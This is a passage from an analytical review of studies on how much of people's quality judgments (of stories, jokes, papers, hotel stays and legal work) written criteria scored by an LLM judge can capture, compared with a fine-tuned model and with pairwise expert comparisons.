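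The researchers dealt with spurious features in three ways. When a feature was present in more than 60% of the texts, they compared only texts that shared it. They deleted features that could be removed, such as signatures and web links. For the rest, they estimated how much of a predictor's score the spurious features could account for and subtracted that amount. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the procedure detected the mark.

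The 0.665 and 0.792 figures leave out the final subtraction, which lowers the full model's figure for stories to 0.737. The share therefore depends on which figures one compares.

| Criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own search (0.665) | Before subtraction (0.792) | 57% |
| All methods (0.703) | Before subtraction (0.792) | 70% |
| Researchers' own search (0.665) | After subtraction (0.737) | 70% |
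| All methods (0.703) | After subtraction (0.737) | 86% |

The last two rows overstate the criteria's share, because they remove the benefit of the spurious features only from the full model. A fairer comparison gives those features to both the criteria and the full model. The score of the researchers' own criteria then rises to 0.69, and the full model adds another 0.099, so the criteria's share is about 66%. The gap for stories appears in every version, but its size is far less certain than a single percentage suggests.

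Other gaps are less certain. After the effect of spurious features such as length was subtracted, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of 13 tasks. Spangher and colleagues consider the other ten uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality that happens to accompany those features. That is a fair defence, but spurious signals may still have inflated the scores behind the gaps in those ten tasks.

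The researchers acknowledge that statistics alone can't determine which features are spurious. Their 70 spurious features for stories include short paragraphs, blank lines and the number of dialogue marks. But someone reading on a phone might well prefer short paragraphs, and for that reader paragraph length is an ordinary criterion that a program can check.

### Estimating the value of undiscovered criteria

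A list might also fall short because the search stopped too early. Spangher and colleagues estimated how much a longer search could add by borrowing from capture-recapture, a family of methods ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not seen. If nearly every animal in the latest catch belongs to a known species, few species are probably left to find.

Suppose the last round of a search proposes 40 criteria, and 10 of them have never come up before. The share of new proposals, $m$, is 0.25. If the search has raised the AUC by $G$, the bound on what remains is

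$$G \times \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

The criteria already found make up an estimated $1-m$ of what the search tends to propose, so they have added $G/(1-m)$ per unit of that share. If the missing criteria are worth no more per unit, they can add at most $mG/(1-m)$. With a gain of 0.02 and an $m$ of 0.25, the bound is about 0.007. If 24 of the 40 proposals had been new, $m$ would have been 0.6 and the bound 0.03. For stories, a gain of 0.015 and an $m$ of 0.367 give a bound of 0.009. (The main text of the paper defines $G$ as the gain from the last round, but its calculations use the gain from the whole search.)

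The bound assumes that the search tends to find valuable criteria early. A single rare but powerful criterion would invalidate the bound, but for stories that criterion would have to be worth at least 22 times as much as the best round of the search.

Spangher and colleagues tested the bound by stopping seven searches early and checking whether later gains stayed below it. A footnote reports that the bound held at all 30 stopping points, but the detailed results show that it held at 18, was borderline at 2 and failed at 10. Most failures came in the first two rounds. From the third round on, the bound held in 13 of 16 cases.

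The formula's bound was less reliable for the other discovery methods, which exceeded it in 10 of 13 tasks. For stories, they added 0.038 to the researchers' own criteria, about four times the bound. The formula evidently limits what one search would find if it continued, but not what a different search might find.

The researchers therefore added the bound to the combined score from all the methods, which gives a ceiling of 0.712 for stories and a share of 73%. They did not recalculate the bound for the combined search, so this ceiling could also be too low. Across the 13 tasks, the average share is 62% with their own criteria and 79% with the higher ceiling. The full model stays ahead in 12 of the 13 tasks, but in one by only 0.001.

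### Differences between fields and types of judgment

The shares below are calculated from the paper's main results, which use the researchers' own criteria and subtract nothing for spurious features. Two tasks count as roughly 100% because the criteria matched or nearly matched the full model.

| Field | Tasks | Median share | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | 92% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74% |
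| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68% |
| Fiction | 5 | 66% | 27% |
| Academic papers | 3 | 61% | 58% |

Written criteria capture most of what the full model learned about humour, which Spangher and colleagues had expected to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Programs capture little of it (a median of 30%). For jokes on Reddit, one of the two strongest criteria is misdirection followed by a reveal. The other is whether people would share the joke, which hardly explains why it is funny. An LLM judge can apply that criterion only by drawing on its existing knowledge of popular jokes, so part of the 85% that written criteria capture may come from unstated knowledge inside the judge.

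In mathematics, programs that check correctness barely predict which answer the asker will accept (an AUC of at most 0.55). Criteria such as whether the argument is brief and clear predict this better, with an AUC of about 0.65.

The lowest share, 27%, is for posts that moderators removed from four Reddit communities about books and stories. Much of that shortfall comes from using one list for communities with different rules. When the researchers fitted the criteria to r/books alone, the AUC was 0.837, compared with 0.606 for all four together. A low share can therefore mean that the list covers too many groups, rather than that any one group's preference can't be written down.

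The gaps for academic papers are also less certain than they appear in the table. For acceptance at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the full model falls below the criteria after subtracting the spurious features. For papers chosen as conference highlights, undiscovered criteria could close the gap. The gap for citations is larger than the bound, but it is based on only 478 papers.

The median share also varied with the type of judgment, from 91% for curation to 86% for verdicts and 71% for community votes. Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group holds in shared norms that change too often for anyone to write down. A simpler possibility is that people in large crowds have different tastes, and a short list describes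 that mixture badly. The researchers could not separate the two explanations because most of their data record only totals.

### Texts that the criteria undervalued

To find out what the criteria had missed, two annotators examined 50 texts per task that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria. These included a BBC article about people who can't form mental images and a horror story about tall, pale creatures with dark smiles. The annotators found something distinctive within the text itself in 62% of cases, most often clear writing or a twist. In 22%, the text stood out from others of its kind, usually because it was novel. Texts that scored poorly under the full model often relied on clichés, such as obvious puns.

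"Clear" and "novel" are familiar words that any designer could put on a list. The annotators could recognize these qualities but often had trouble describing them further, which would make it hard for an LLM judge to apply them. Novelty is also hard to judge because an LLM judge that reads one story at a time can't compare it with others on the forum, while the full model was trained on thousands of them.

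When the criteria and the full model ranked different stories first for the same prompt, the readers' favourite was the full model's top story about 1.5 times as often as the criteria's. For citations, the ratio was 4.4 to 1.

### Rival explanations for the gap

Spangher and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Too few criteria:** Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score for stories from 0.607 to 0.665, where it levelled off.
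- **A weak judge:** Better prompts added at most 0.05, and an ideal judge would add an estimated 0.031 at most. Combining seven judges added about 0.005 in the two tasks where the researchers tried it.
- **A poor way of combining scores:** Decision trees, neural networks and other methods did no better. For stories, the part of the full model's score that the criteria could not reproduce accounted for 85% of the gap.
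- **Familiar texts:** In five tasks, the gap was no larger for texts that Llama could have seen before the study than for newer ones.
- **A mixture of genres:** Separate lists for different subfields did not close the gap in the eight tasks tested, although separating communities helped greatly with moderators' removals.

They also tried to identify what was missing using the annotators' notes, the texts with the largest gaps and a sparse autoencoder trained on the full model's internal features. None of these narrowed the gap by more than 0.025. The search was thorough, but it could rule out only the explanations that were tested. Spangher and colleagues therefore don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't state.

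Readers in the study didn't explain their choices, so the study tests lists of criteria rather than the reasons readers give. A reader who upvoted the horror story might have written that the smiles were creepier than any threat, which would have been informative even if no general criterion about smiles predicts votes. The results can suggest how much of a shared preference a list might capture, but not whether readers know why they like a story.

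### Ratings that the criteria scores do not explain

A model scored the criteria in Spangher and colleagues' study, but the criteria still leave a lot unexplained when the people who make the overall judgment score them themselves. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied hotel guests and conference reviewers who gave both an overall rating and scores for particular qualities. Kitch and Shah allowed any rule under which a higher score on one quality never lowers the overall rating, rather than assuming a weighted sum.

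In 332,349 Tripadvisor reviews from 2019, guests scored value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. A weighted sum of these scores predicted their overall ratings with an average squared error of 0.245, and the flexible rule reduced this to 0.217. Even the best-fitting rule for the test data, chosen using those same ratings, had an error of 0.204, which is equivalent to being off by about 0.45 stars. Better ways of combining the six scores can therefore remove very little of the remaining error.

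Kitch and Shah conclude that no function of the criteria scores can explain a large amount of the variability. Their calculation covers only rules of the kind described above, though a cleaner room probably wouldn't make a guest like a hotel less. More importantly, the unexplained variability includes carelessness and differences between guests. Two guests with identical scores may rate the hotel differently because one cares more about location, so the unexplained variability need not come from a missing criterion.

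They also analysed 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, where reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. One extra point on a criterion was associated with about 0.4 more points on the overall ten-point scale when the other scores were low, and about 1.2 when they were high. A weighted sum can't represent that pattern. In a typical review, the overall rating differed by 0.8 points from the one implied by the criterion scores. In a simplified model of the decision process, replacing every overall rating with the implied one would reverse 16% of accept-or-reject decisions.

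Kitch and Shah treat these differences mainly as a source of unfairness, since a paper's outcome depends on who reviews it, but they accept that a reviewer may have noticed something outside the three criteria. They suggest using reviewers' written comments to improve predictions.

### Lawyers' rubrics and lawyers' comparisons

A rubric can also miss a difference that experts see when they compare two texts. For *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers assessed AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. The researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored one output from each level using a rubric written by legal experts, or compared such outputs in pairs.

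| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations look further apart than the individual judgments because they pool many lawyers' judgments on each task. There are only three levels to order, so a modest majority for the better output is enough to get the order right. The rubrics often failed to separate the levels at all, because about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

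The experiment shows that the supplied rubrics missed the difference between the quality levels, perhaps because lawyers recognise strategic judgment or persuasiveness without being able to list its parts. But the quality levels came from written instructions specifying how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance Claude should show. A rubric with those six criteria might have recovered the order well, so the experiment doesn't show that words can't describe the difference.

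Comparing two texts is also easier than scoring one alone. The advantage appeared among less experienced lawyers too, who should have less tacit knowledge, and it was smallest among the most senior. Length also accounted for part of the advantage, as the earlier estimate of two thirds indicates. An experiment could separate a rubric's content from how people use it by asking lawyers to compare two outputs on each criterion and to score single outputs overall without a rubric.

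### What "cannot be articulated" might mean

People may be unable to put a quality into words, current models may be unable to state and apply it, or it may be impossible for anyone to express as a rule. Spangher and colleagues' results bear mostly on the limits of current models, because LLMs proposed most of the criteria, an LLM judge applied all of them, and no expert wrote a rubric for the study. With one set of criteria for stories, the AUC ranged from 0.619 with the weakest of five judges to 0.660 with the strongest. How much of a preference counts as articulated will therefore change as judges improve, even if the criteria stay the same.

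People may be able to describe more of their preferences than the lists contain. When models generated new stories, the criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Writing teachers discuss all four, and readers might mention them in a rationale. But it is much easier to use the word "voice" than to explain it well enough for a stranger to score it.

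A shared preference can probably be written down if the description can be any length. The full model is a program with about eight billion numbers, all of which could be printed. The printout could be used to predict readers' votes, but it would be useless as a rubric. A more useful question is how much of a preference fits into a list short enough for people to understand and apply.

A fixed list may also fail to capture some standards because people change them. If a forum's readers reward surprise endings, writers will supply more of them, until the endings stop being surprising. A written criterion could therefore describe what readers liked last year but fail to predict which stories they will like next year. Spangher and colleagues discuss a similar example from Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch, a love letter, which can't follow a formula and still be genuine.

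Experienced readers could score stories for voice and subtext without seeing the votes, to test whether the gap comes from the written criteria or from how the LLM judge applies them. If adding their scores closed much of the gap, that would suggest people can name and apply what the judge missed. If the gap stayed the same, the readers could discuss the stories that the full model still predicted better and try to agree on a new criterion before scoring a fresh set.
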